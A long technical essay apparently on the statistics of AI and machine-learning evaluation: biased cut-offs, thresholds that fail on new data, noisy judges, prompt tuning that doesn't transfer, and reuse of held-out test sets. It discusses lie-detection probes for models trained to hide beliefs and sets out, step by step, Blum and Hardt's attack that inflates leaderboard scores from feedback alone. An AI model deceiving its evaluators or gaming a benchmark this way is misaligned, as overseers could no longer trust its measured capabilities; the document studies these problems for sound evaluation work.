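This is consistent with a mild search. With 100 sick and 100 healthy people, the limit that covers every cut-off allows an error of 13.6 percentage points in either rate, but the typical excess was about two points. The limit has to hold in 95% of samples and for the worst cut-off, so it is a poor guide to how large the bias usually is.

Real patient data can show more bias. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* drew simulated studies from a large database and compared the results at each study's best cut-off with the results at a cut-off of 8 in the whole database.

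| People in the study | Sensitivity overstated by |
|---|---|
| 100 | 6.4 points |
| 200 | 4.9 points |
| 500 | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 1.8 points |

Specificity stayed within about one point throughout. One likely reason is that far fewer people in such samples have depression than don't, so sensitivity is the noisier rate and chance can inflate it more when the threshold is chosen on the same data. An AI evaluator with thousands of benign prompts and 50 harmful ones should expect the same pattern, with nearly all the overestimate in the detection rate.

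The cut-off can be less stable than the accuracy estimate. *Data driven methods distort optimal cutoffs and accuracy estimates* (2021) used a database of 13,255 people who had taken a questionnaire for depression around childbirth. Across 1,000 samples of 100 people, the "optimal" cut-off ranged from 5 to 17. With 500 people, it still ranged from 6 to 14. Youden's index is often nearly flat around its peak, so chance determines which of many similar cut-offs scores highest.

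Leeflang and colleagues tried three remedies, including smoothing the ROC curve and assuming a distribution for the scores. These reduced the bias but did worse when their assumptions were wrong. Choosing the cut-off in advance, or reporting results from a separate set of patients, avoids the bias.

### Carrying a cut-off to different data

Every guarantee so far applies to new examples of the same kind as the calibration examples. Detectors are seldom used only on such data, and the error from applying them to other data can be much larger than the error from chance.

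*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) measured a guardrail for AI agents that flags replies according to their text. The researchers set a cut-off that flagged none of the legitimate replies from two models (192 each), then applied it to legitimate replies that used new request templates and source formats. The guardrail flagged 15 of 192 for one model (7.8%) and 69 of 192 for the other (35.9%). If the original replies were independent, zero flags in 192 would support a true rate of at most 1.6% at 95% confidence, so luck is a very unlikely explanation for the 35.9% rate. But replies from the same template resemble each other and aren't fully independent, so the real limit is higher. Templates and formats changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The higher cut-off also reduced the number of detections. For the first model, the guardrail caught only one of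 the 19 cases it was meant to catch, down from 11.

Detectors of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) can have the same problem. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that curated collections of benign prompts can differ substantially from what real users type. A detector that looks well calibrated on curated prompts may therefore have a very different false-positive rate in use. Adding more curated prompts to the calibration set wouldn't fix this, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the rate on curated prompts.

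Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie-detection cut-offs across an even larger change between task sets. They set each detector's cut-off to flag 1% of a model's responses to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions. They then applied it to models told to lie about trivia, and to 13 models trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of honest answers left unflagged. A detector that guesses scores 0.5.

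| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The two AUROC columns don't depend on the cut-off, so they help separate worse ranking from a misplaced cut-off. Both probes got worse at ranking lies above honest answers and ended up equally good at it, but the Apollo probe was then hardly better than guessing, while the other kept part of its accuracy. If scores follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best cut-off. By that standard, about half of the Apollo probe's loss came from worse ranking and half from a misplaced cut-off. This split is approximate because the figures are medians over several models and real scores may not be bell-shaped.

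Mistakes in calibration can matter as much as a change of data. An earlier study reported that the Apollo probe detected at least 96% of lies at a 1% false-positive rate. When Cooney and colleagues repeated that work, they found that the released code set the cut-off from individual token scores, although the detector judges whole responses by their average score. With the cut-off set on whole responses, the detection rate on one test set fell from 96% to 73.2%.

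Cooney and colleagues also had a language model judge read the tested model's reasoning and rate, from 0 to 10, its confidence that the model was lying. They chose a cut-off of 8 by hand and didn't tune it. This avoids the bias that comes from picking the threshold with the best results, but it doesn't set the false-positive rate at a particular level. The judge's balanced accuracy on the trained models was 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only models whose reasoning revealed the lie.

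Some measures of a detector's performance change with the dataset even when the detector stays the same. *HalluScan* (2026) tuned cut-offs for detecting false statements by language models and moved them between subjects. It scored them by F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct. F1 was 0.82 to 0.85 when cut-offs moved between subjects with many false statements, but 0.06 on common-sense questions, where only 5 of 200 answers were false. Much of that drop would occur with any detector. For example, a detector with a detection rate of 84% and a false-positive rate of 16% has an F1 of 0.91 when 93% of answers are false and 0.21 when 2.5% are. Evaluators who move a cut-off should therefore report these two rates separately for each dataset.

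Recalibrating is often possible, because ranking a few hundred benign examples from the new setting by score is enough to restore a guaranteed false-positive rate. It can't restore the detector's ability to score positive examples above benign ones, so the detection rate may be very low. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) compares a cut-off carried over from another dataset with one tuned on the target dataset's calibration examples, and tests both on the same held-out examples. The difference between the two results shows how much performance is lost by reusing the cut-off. Separating luck from differences between tasks for a whole configuration takes a more elaborate design.

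### Decision thresholds and imperfect judges

A decision threshold applies to a model's overall result. A developer might restrict a model if it can complete 60% of a set of dangerous tasks, or refuse to release one that gives harmful answers more than 10% of the time.

Sampling error alone makes it unsafe to compare a score directly with such a threshold. On 200 tasks, a model with a true pass rate of 62% will score below 60% more than a quarter of the time. If the developer wants to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 60%, it should require a score of 54% or lower.

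An automated judge's mistakes also move the threshold. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives the adjustment. If the limit on the true failure rate is $\alpha$, the matching limit on the failure rate that the judge reports is

$$\alpha'=\text{FPR}+(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,\alpha,$$

where TPR is the judge's detection rate for real failures and FPR is the rate at which it fails acceptable answers. Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly fails 5% of acceptable ones. A true rate of 10% then appears as $0.05+0.85\times0.10$, or 13.5%. A developer who compared the judge's figure with 10% would reject a model measured at 12%, although its true rate would be about 8%.

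The judge's error rates are estimated from a small set of human-labelled answers, so they are uncertain too. If the 5% was estimated from 100 acceptable answers, its standard error is 2.2 percentage points, and the adjusted limit is uncertain by about 2 points. Changing the judge's cut-off changes both error rates, so the evaluator has to recalculate the limit each time.

### When earlier models set the threshold

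Sometimes a decision threshold comes from experience with earlier models. For example, experts might have studied six models in depth and judged three of them dangerous. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the safe models score 22%, 31% and 38%, and the dangerous ones score 52%, 61% and 70%. A threshold of 45% separates the two groups perfectly. Each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the threshold looks well supported.

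But the threshold was set using six models, so its sample size is six. Using 5,000 tasks would make each model's score more precise but would still leave only three examples of a dangerous model.

If a benchmark were unrelated to danger, it would rank the models randomly, and the three dangerous ones would have a 1 in 20 (5%) chance of taking the top three places. That chance grows quickly if the evaluator tried several benchmarks and kept one that worked. The table shows the chances for different numbers of models. Its last column assumes that the evaluator sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known dangerous model, and that the next dangerous model is a random draw from the same population.

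| Safe and dangerous models | Perfect separation by luck, one benchmark | At least one success in 20 independent benchmarks | Chance that the next dangerous model scores below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 17% | 97% | 33% |
| 3 and 3 | 5% | 64% | 25% |
| 5 and 5 | 0.4% | 8% | 17% |

To be 95% confident that a threshold misses no more than 10% of dangerous models, an evaluator using the ranking method of Tong and colleagues needs 29 known dangerous models, which almost no evaluator has.

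Even these figures are generous. Models from the same developer share data and methods, so six models may amount to two or three independent ones. Newer models also tend to be better at everything, so a school mathematics benchmark could separate three recent dangerous models from three older safe ones. It would then flag the next strong model whether or not that model was dangerous.

Noël's study of probes gives some evidence that adding tasks can help very little. Noël estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the differences between four models' scores would recur with other prompts and test examples. The estimate was 0.018 with a single choice of prompts. Unlimited test examples would have raised it only to 0.021, while unlimited prompt wordings would have raised it to 0.541. Noël studied probe scores rather than pass rates, so the exact numbers won't carry over to other evaluations.

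An evaluator with only a few earlier models can at least publish the whole gap between the two groups' scores. In the example, any threshold between 38% and 52% separates the six models equally well, so they don't settle how to classify a new model that scores 44%. If missing a dangerous model is the worse mistake, the evaluator can act on any score above 38%. The new model also needs the same elicitation effort as the earlier ones.

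It is better to justify the threshold without using the earlier scores. For instance, evaluators could ask experts which tasks someone would have to complete to cause serious harm, and register the resulting pass rate before testing any model. The six earlier models can then serve as a check on the threshold because nobody will have used them to choose it, although six is still a small sample.

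## Measuring whether a tuned setting transfers to different tasks

Any part of a configuration can stop working when the tasks change, just as a cut-off can. Say the university tuned a prompt on history essays, and the prompt includes an instruction to reward a clear thesis in the opening paragraph. The instruction helps on history essays because the human markers reward a thesis too, but it is useless for laboratory reports, which don't have one.

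None of the corrections for multiple comparisons can detect this. Write $P$ for the population of history essays and $Q$ for the population of laboratory reports. The tuned prompt $\hat a$ has a different true gain over the baseline $a_0$ in each:

$$G_P=\mathbb{E}_{W\sim P}\left[\mu(W,\hat a)-\mu(W,a_0)\right],\qquad G_Q=\mathbb{E}_{W\sim Q}\left[\mu(W,\hat a)-\mu(W,a_0)\right].$$

The Bonferroni correction, the Reality Check and repeated splitting all use tasks from $P$, so they limit only the error in an estimate of $G_P$. An untouched report set of history essays has the same limitation, however large it is. The limitation also applied to the trading rule that survived a correction for thousands of attempts but earned little over the next ten years.

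### Comparing three gains

To measure whether a tuned prompt transfers to laboratory reports, the evaluator has to run both the tuned prompt and the baseline on three sets of tasks. With only the tuned prompt's scores, the evaluator couldn't tell whether a drop came from the tuning or from the reports being harder to grade.

| Task set | Baseline | Tuned prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning set (history essays) | 40% | 58% | 18 points |
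| Held-out history essays | 41% | 53% | 12 points |
| Laboratory reports | 30% | 34% | 4 points |

From the first row to the last, the tuned prompt's score drops by 24 points and the baseline's by 10, so the tuned prompt loses 14 points of its advantage. It loses six of those points on fresh essays of the same kind (the middle row), so they were selection optimism. It loses the other eight when the kind of task changes, and these are the transfer loss. The remaining four of the original 18 points carry over to laboratory reports.

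Without the middle row, the university would know that it had lost 14 points but not why. The remedy depends on the cause. A larger tuning set reduces selection optimism, but more history essays won't make the prompt better suited to laboratory reports.

Subtracting the baseline only roughly corrects for difficulty, because the same improvement can add fewer points on harder tasks. On the held-out essays, tuning multiplied the odds of a correct grade by 1.62. The same increase in odds would raise a 30% baseline to 41%, a gain of 11 points, so difficulty explains only about one of the eight points lost. But with a 3% baseline, the gain would shrink to 1.8 points even if the prompt worked just as well. Evaluators should be wary of any transfer loss measured on tasks with a baseline close to 0% or 100%.

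The result also depends on the baseline. If someone had tuned the old prompt on history essays years ago, its drop from 41% to 30% would include a transfer loss, and the new prompt would seem to transfer to laboratory reports better than it does.

In its elicitation guidelines, METR also recommends testing a less closely fitted version of an agent if the evaluator suspects it has overfitted to the development tasks. Suppose an early draft of the tuned prompt scores 37% on the laboratory reports and the final version scores 34%. The later edits may have hurt performance on these reports. The university could return to the draft, but it would need fresh reports to score it.

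### How many tasks the comparison needs

The transfer loss is a difference between two gains measured on different tasks, so their errors add up:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{loss}}=\sqrt{\frac{s_P^2}{n_P}+\frac{s_Q^2}{n_Q}}.$$

Here $n_P$ and $n_Q$ are the numbers of held-out tasks from the old and new populations, and $s_P$ and $s_Q$ are the standard deviations of the per-task difference between the two prompts. If the prompts get different results on about a fifth of the tasks, each standard deviation is about 45 points. The table assumes this standard deviation, equal numbers of tasks in the two sets, and a one-sided test at the 5% level.

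| Tasks in each set | Standard error of the loss | Loss with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.0 points | 22 points |
| 100 | 6.4 points | 16 points |
| 200 | 4.5 points | 11 points |
| 400 | 3.2 points | 8 points |
| 800 | 2.3 points | 6 points |

Detecting a loss of 8 points takes exactly 392 tasks in each set, or 784 in total, while detecting a gain of 8 points on one set takes only 196. The smaller set contributes most of the error, so a very large new set can't make up for a small old one. If either set has fewer than 196 tasks, the chance of detecting an 8-point loss stays below 80% however many tasks the other has.

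Most evaluations have too few tasks to reliably detect whether a tuned setting transfers, so it is easy to mistake a lack of evidence of a loss for successful transfer. With 50 tasks in each set, the test would miss the loss of the entire 12-point gain about 62% of the time. An evaluator with so few tasks should publish the 95% confidence interval. For a measured loss of 8 points, it would run from a loss of about 26 points to an improvement of about 10.

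A department that grades only laboratory reports needs to know whether the tuned prompt beats the baseline on its own reports, which the last row of the first table shows. It can skip the comparison between gains.

### Tuning for transfer

An evaluator who wants a prompt to work on new kinds of task should include several kinds in the search. Suppose the university has essays from four subjects, with far more from history than from the others. For simplicity, treat the figures below as the true percentage-point gains of two prompts over the baseline.

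| | History (60% of essays) | Philosophy (20%) | Economics (10%) | Law (10%) | Average over essays | Average over subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | +16 | +9 | +2 | −3 | +11.3 | +6.0 |
| Prompt B | +8 | +7 | +6 | +5 | +7.3 | +6.5 |

A search that pools all the essays picks A, mostly because of the history essays. Giving each subject equal weight favours B, which is the safer choice for a subject the university hasn't tried yet. If future essays will come from the same four subjects in the same proportions, A is better.

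Another rule is to choose the prompt with the highest gain in its worst subject, but noise in the measured scores makes this rule unreliable. With 100 essays per subject, each measured gain has a standard error of 4.5 points. Even if a prompt's true gain were the same in all four subjects, its lowest measured gain would be about 4.6 points below the true gain on average. The average gain across subjects is less noisy, so it is a better default, and the evaluator can also reject any prompt with clear evidence of harm in some subject.

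The whole procedure, with families of tasks in place of subjects, is:

1. Group the tasks by family or source, and put at least one family aside for the final report.
2. Leave out one of the remaining families, tune on the others, and measure the gain on the one left out. Repeat this for each family.
3. Use these gains to choose between ways of tuning, such as free rewriting and short edits only.
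4. Run the chosen way of tuning on all the families except the ones put aside, and freeze the result.
5. Run it and the baseline on fresh tasks from the familiar families and on the families put aside. Report every family separately.

Step 2 resembles nested cross-validation, except that each split holds out a whole kind of task. If the university has a fixed list of prompts, it can choose the one with the highest average gain across subjects, and use the splits to estimate how well this rule works on a subject that wasn't used to choose the prompt.

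For a claim about new task families, the number of families tested matters as well as the number of tasks. If true gains vary between families with a standard deviation of 6 points, an estimate of the average gain from 400 tasks in four families has a standard error of 3.8 points. Spreading the 400 tasks across 20 families would reduce it to 2.6 points. A final test on one new family supports a claim about that family but provides little evidence about others.

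METR's distinction between spurious failures and tradeoffs implies that fixes for spurious failures should transfer to other tasks, while fixes for tradeoffs may not. For example, special code to read one awkward website is useless on other sites. An evaluator could test this prediction by making one fix at a time and comparing its gain across task families.

In its guide to autonomy evaluations, METR used a mixed collection of new tasks to measure the effect of its own elicitation work, to avoid overfitting to the tasks that had informed its agent program.

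### Prompts and agent programs on other tasks

Early work on prompts found that a gain from rewording a prompt could become a loss on a similar dataset. *The language of prompting* (Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova, 2023) compared prompts with the same meaning but different grammar or vocabulary. On one collection of film reviews, phrasing the instruction as a question instead of a statement raised the average accuracy of a small model, OPT 1.3b, from 65% to 88%. On another, it lowered accuracy from 72% to 58%. For a larger model trained to follow instructions, questions did better on that second collection too, by 19 points. These models are now very old, so the effects may differ in size for current ones.

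*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested an automatic procedure that uses an agent's failures to rewrite the program around the model. The tests covered three models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. When the procedure searched and was scored on the same 89 tasks, the average pass rate rose from 67.6% to 69.7%. In a separate experiment, the procedure searched on 45 tasks, chose a program using 10 others, and was scored on the remaining 34. The average pass rate on those 34 tasks was 63.2% both before and after. One model gained 1.2 points, one stayed the same and one lost 1.4.

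This result is weaker evidence of severe overfitting than Wang and colleagues take it to be. If the old and new programs got different results on a fifth of the tasks, the gain on 34 tasks would have a standard error of nearly 8 points for one model, or somewhat less with the two runs they averaged, so the experiment could not detect a true gain of two points. Ten tasks are also far too few to choose a program reliably, and a better search might have found one that improved results on the 34 tasks as well. The experiment can't measure transfer loss, because the 34 tasks came from the same benchmark as the others.

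*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) compared gains across different kinds of task. Rodionov ran one agent, with the same code and tools, on puzzle games, mazes and Terminal-Bench. He then changed a single instruction so that the agent would stop and report when stuck or uncertain. When it did, a script sent it a reminder of the goal and an instruction to continue.

| Benchmark | Comparisons | Change in average score |
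|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (puzzle games) | 4 | +1.4 to +7.3 points |
| AGI Maze | 8 | −0.2 to +5.2 points |
| Terminal-Bench | – | Small, in both directions |

The instruction helped in two settings where the agent has to explore and did little in the third, Terminal-Bench. Terminal-Bench tasks may cause this kind of confusion less often, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation. An agent program built for ARC-AGI-3 still did better on those games. Rodionov recovered 34–60% of the difference by letting the script restart a game whenever the agent lost. That change suits games in which an agent can lose and restart, so there is no reason to expect the same gain on command-line tasks.

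His maze experiment shows that a setting can also fail to transfer between models. Practising on seven tutorial mazes before the real one lowered the scores of agents that used GPT-5.5. With GPT-5.6 Sol, practice raised scores at one level of reasoning effort and had small, mixed effects at a higher one. To test transfer between models, an evaluator can run the baseline and the tuned configuration with both models on the same held-out tasks. Using the same tasks cancels some of the random variation from task selection, so this comparison needs fewer tasks than a comparison between two task sets.

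A gain may also come from extra computation. Rodionov's new instruction made the agent use more tokens, and he couldn't separate the effect of the extra work from that of better procedure. Wang and colleagues gave the original program the same budget as the automatic search. When the model could make five attempts and pick the best itself without seeing test results, the average rose from 68.2% to 72.3%. The rewritten programs reached only 67.4%. The baseline should therefore get the same budget as the tuned configuration on every task set.

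### Public and hidden games in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. It is unusually good for studying transfer because most of its games are secret. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The designers deliberately gave the hidden games different mechanics from the public ones.

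The paper distinguishes two kinds of overfitting. An agent program can overfit to particular games. As an extreme example, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. A program can also overfit to ARC-AGI-3 as a whole, for instance by containing strategies for its style of game. Testing on hidden games reveals only the first kind, because these strategies help on hidden games too. Detecting the second kind requires a different benchmark, as in Rodionov's study.

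Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build agent programs using only three of the games, then tested the programs on the full public set. One program raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but on another game, BP35, the model scored 0.0% with and without it. Neither game was among the three the researchers had worked with, so the program transferred almost perfectly to one new game and not at all to the other. The paper concludes that performance on seen games doesn't carry over to unseen ones, but this example is more mixed.

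Contestants have reported similar trouble. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), the third-placed entrant found that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the competition leaderboard. He got his best run with all of the extra machinery he had built switched off. The winning team reported that hand-crafted tools made its agent worse. These are anecdotes from successful entrants, but they suggest caution about adding special tools based on public scores.

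Comparing public and hidden scores can't measure how much of a gain fails to transfer, because the two sets differ in difficulty and it's unclear which is harder. The ARC-AGI-3 launch paper describes the public games as easier, but ARC Prize's testing policy now describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. The policy accepts a submitted ARC-AGI-3 result if its public and semi-private scores are within 15 points of each other. Suppose a baseline scores 10% on both sets, and a new agent program scores 40% on the public games and 26% on the semi-private ones. The program would pass this check even though its gain over the baseline falls from 30 points to 16.

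The scoring formula also rewards the same improvement differently on different levels. A level's score is the human's number of actions divided by the agent's, squared, up to a cap. Halving the agent's number of actions therefore raises the score by 75 points (from 25% to 100%) if the agent used to need twice as many as the human, but by only 19 points (from 6% to 25%) if it needed four times as many.

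Even with baselines on both sets, the number of games limits how small a transfer loss can be detected. Wang and colleagues published game-by-game results for a procedure that lets an agent revise its own memory, skills and tools as it plays. With Claude Opus 4.8, the procedure raised the average on the public games from 43.3% to 77.5%, but the change in individual games ranged from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 99, with a standard deviation of about 35 points. If gains varied as much on the hidden games, a comparison of 25 public games with 55 semi-private ones would have a standard error of 8.4 points and would reliably detect only a transfer loss of 21 points or more.

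That procedure also starts over on each game, so the tools it writes for one game aren't meant for the next. The procedure itself could transfer, and running it on hidden games would test that.

Developers can still measure selection optimism themselves by tuning on 15 of the public games and keeping the other ten untouched as the middle set. Ten games give a very noisy estimate, with a standard error of about 11 points for a gain this variable, but that is enough to expose a program that has mostly memorised the games it saw. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the games became public, so their training data may have included material about the games. For such models, any public game may be contaminated, including the ten held out from tuning.

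Published comparisons sometimes change both the agent program and the task set. NVIDIA reports that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's ARC-AGI-3 score from a 30% baseline to 100%. The baseline matches the verified score of 30.16% in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and ARC Prize measures verified scores on the semi-private games. If the 100% comes from the public games, the 70-point difference reflects both a better agent program and different tasks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* accepts results that developers measure themselves on the public games, so it is easy to compare scores from different task sets by accident.

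### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with two agent programs. The Standard harness gives every provider's model the same minimal interface and lets it keep notes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

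| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The widely quoted figures of 62.7% and 99.9% are each the best of six scores in their column. Selection explains very little of the gap, because the worst score with the Provider Adapter is still 34 points above the best one without it. The gap shows how much a score can depend on how a system manages memory. It isn't transfer loss, because the tasks were the same. The table also shows that settings interact, since reasoning effort made a difference of up to 45 points with one harness and about three with the other. An evaluator who had tuned the effort level with the Standard harness would have learned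 almost nothing useful about the other harness.

The Standard result suits comparisons between models, while the Provider Adapter result describes what Astra can do with its developer's tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's Provider Adapter score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's Standard score of 7.8%. When both models use the Standard harness, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%.

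Some indirect evidence suggests that the settings transfer. In July, after investigating GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, OpenAI switched on the same two kinds of feature and ran the model on the public games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a rise from 13.3% to 38.3%. The settings then produced an even larger gain on hidden games with a newer model, Astra, at maximum effort. OpenAI also uses them in its ordinary products, so they aren't specific to these games. But the model and the games changed together, and Astra's score was so close to 100% that the gain could not have been much larger, so the two results don't measure transfer loss.

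They also don't show how much the settings would help on other kinds of task. Preserving reasoning between requests can't help with a question that the model answers in a single reply, and it probably helps most in long games where the player has to remember what it has discovered. To find out how far the benefit extends, an evaluator would have to run Astra with and without these settings on a different benchmark.

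## Using the same held-out tasks more than once

ARC Prize uses the same semi-private games to test one model after another. A developer that gets a low score could change its system and resubmit it, learning what raises the score without seeing a hidden game. The first score from an untouched report set needs no correction, but the report set becomes a tuning set once the developer uses a score to guide its next attempt.

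If the university tries ten equally good prompts on the same 100 report essays, and the prompts' scores have a correlation of 0.8, the best score will be 3.4 points too high on average. The inflation can be much larger if the university uses the scores to identify which changes seemed to help and then combines them.

### An attack that uses only scores

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how far this can go. They studied Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, where contestants submit answers to a hidden test and see their score on a public leaderboard. On yes-or-no tasks, their attack is a variant of the earlier vote among 50 guessing prompts:

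1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Note the score of each list.
3. Discard every list that scored below 50%.
4. For each task, submit the answer that most of the remaining lists gave.

A random list that scored 51% agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance. The vote adds up these small agreements, while the errors mostly cancel. The table gives the expected scores on 1,000 tasks. On fresh tasks, every entry would score 50%.

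| Random lists submitted | Best single list | Vote of the lists kept |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54.0% | 57% |
| 400 | 54.7% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 55.1% | 71% |

Using ten times as many lists raises the best single score by only about one point but triples the vote's lead over chance, which matches the growth rates given earlier for fixed and adaptive searches. The vote's lead grows this way even though the attacker never sees a task, and even if the scores are rounded, provided that rounding changes no score by more than $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 1.6 points for 4,000 tasks.

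Reusing held-out tasks can inflate scores even when nobody is cheating. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 variables unrelated to the label. The analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in each, then combined the 500 strongest. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on both sets, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. An evaluator does much the same thing by testing possible instructions one at a time on the report set and putting the helpful ones into the final prompt.

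### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm, Thresholdout, that controls the analyst's access to the held-out tasks. It needs a threshold, such as 4 points, and a limit on how many times it may reveal a held-out score.

1. The analyst submits a configuration, and the algorithm scores it on the tuning set and the held-out set.
2. If the two scores differ by less than the threshold plus some random noise, the algorithm returns the tuning score.
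3. Otherwise it returns the held-out score with noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

For example, if a prompt scores 58% on the tuning set and 56% on the held-out set, the analyst sees 58% and learns only that the two scores are close. If a prompt scores 63% and 55%, the analyst might see 55.8%, which is the held-out score plus noise. The noise ensures that no single task has much effect on the answers, so the analyst can't learn enough about individual tasks to fit a configuration to them.

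In the simulation with random labels, this prevented the overfitting. In theory, the number of configurations the algorithm can check grows exponentially with the number of held-out tasks, provided that few of the configurations overfit. But the constants in the proof are so large that the theorem requires about 14 million held-out tasks for 100 configurations, a budget of ten, and answers within 10 points of the truth at 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues used much less noise in their experiment than the proof requires, and say that the theoretical values aren't meant for direct use.

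The method is also impractical for small evaluations. With 100 tasks in each set and a pass rate near 50%, the two scores will differ by more than 4 points about 57% of the time even if the prompt hasn't overfitted. A budget of ten would run out after fewer than 20 such checks. The reusable holdout is better suited to collections of many thousands of tasks.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own remedy is simpler. The organiser publishes a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and rounds it to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise the contestant sees the old score again. With a margin of 2 points, five submissions might go like this:

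| Submission | Measured score | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.1% | 54% |
| 2 | 55.3% | 54% |
| 3 | 56.8% | 56% |
| 4 | 57.9% | 56% |
| 5 | 58.4% | 58% |

The published score can rise only about 50 times, regardless of the number of submissions, so it reveals little about the hidden answers. The attack with random lists fails because most lists produce no new information. For $k$ submissions, the largest error grows roughly as $(\ln k/n)^{1/3}$, compared with $\sqrt{k/n}$ when the organiser publishes every score.

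The guarantee is again weak for small sets. With 100 submissions and the best choice of margin, it limits the error to about 33 points on 1,000 tasks and 7 points on 100,000. It also assumes that each contestant has only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if a contestant has several accounts, the number of tasks needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

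Blum and Hardt give a version of the Ladder without a preset margin. It requires an improvement of more than one standard error, calculated from the differences on each task. They applied it to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, where there had been little overfitting. In the top ten, two entries swapped places in the final ranking and three changed places on the public leaderboard. The Ladder therefore affects honest contestants' rankings very little, and it is worth using even where its guarantee is too loose to report.

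### Releasing only pass or fail

An organiser can reveal even less by answering only whether a configuration reached a required score. Suppose the evaluator follows a fixed search rule in which each answer decides between two follow-ups, as in the earlier ten-round search. After ten answers, there are $2^{10}=1{,}024$ possible sequences, so the rule can end in at most 1,024 different configurations. Applying the earlier bound to all of them, with 1,000 tasks and 95% confidence, gives

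$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 1{,}024+\ln 20}{2\times1{,}000}}\approx0.070.$$

The final configuration's score is therefore at most 7.0 points too high. The rule doesn't have to be written down, because a person who rewrites prompts by intuition would still have reacted in some particular way to each sequence of answers. But the calculation holds only if they learn nothing about the report tasks beyond those answers, so reading even one failed essay invalidates it.

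The same formula shows the price of more detailed feedback.

| What the evaluator learns from each of ten tests | Possible final configurations | Limit on the error, 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | 11 | 5.2 points |
| Pass or fail | 1,024 | 7.0 points |
| Score to the nearest 5 points | 17 trillion | 12.9 points |
| Exact score | about $10^{30}$ | 19.0 points |

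Stopping at the first pass helps because it leaves few possible sequences. Dwork and colleagues' SparseValidate method generalises this by capping how many times one of the two answers can occur. If testing stops at the third pass or after 100 tests, there are at most 166,751 possible sequences and the limit is 8.7 points, compared with 19.0 points without the restriction on passes.

An evaluator could instead divide the 1,000 tasks into ten groups of 100 and test each new configuration on an unused group. The limit would then be 16.3 points if the evaluator could publish any of the ten results. Reusing all 1,000 tasks gives a much lower limit if the evaluator sees only pass or fail after each test, but a slightly higher one if the evaluator sees exact scores.

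### What happened on Kaggle and ImageNet

These limits describe the worst case. To see what happens in practice, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) studied 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Kaggle divides each hidden test into a public part and a private part. Contestants see their public scores throughout the competition, but the private scores determine the winner. If contestants had overfitted to the public part, their public scores would be higher than their private ones.

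In 34 competitions scored by accuracy, submissions showed very little overfitting to the public test set. Public and private scores nearly always agreed closely, and among the top 10% of submissions, public scores were typically inflated by less than one point. One speech-recognition contest had 24,263 submissions on a public set of 3,171 examples. The worst-case formula allows errors of over 100% with those numbers, but the contest's best submissions tended to do slightly better on the private set than on the public one.

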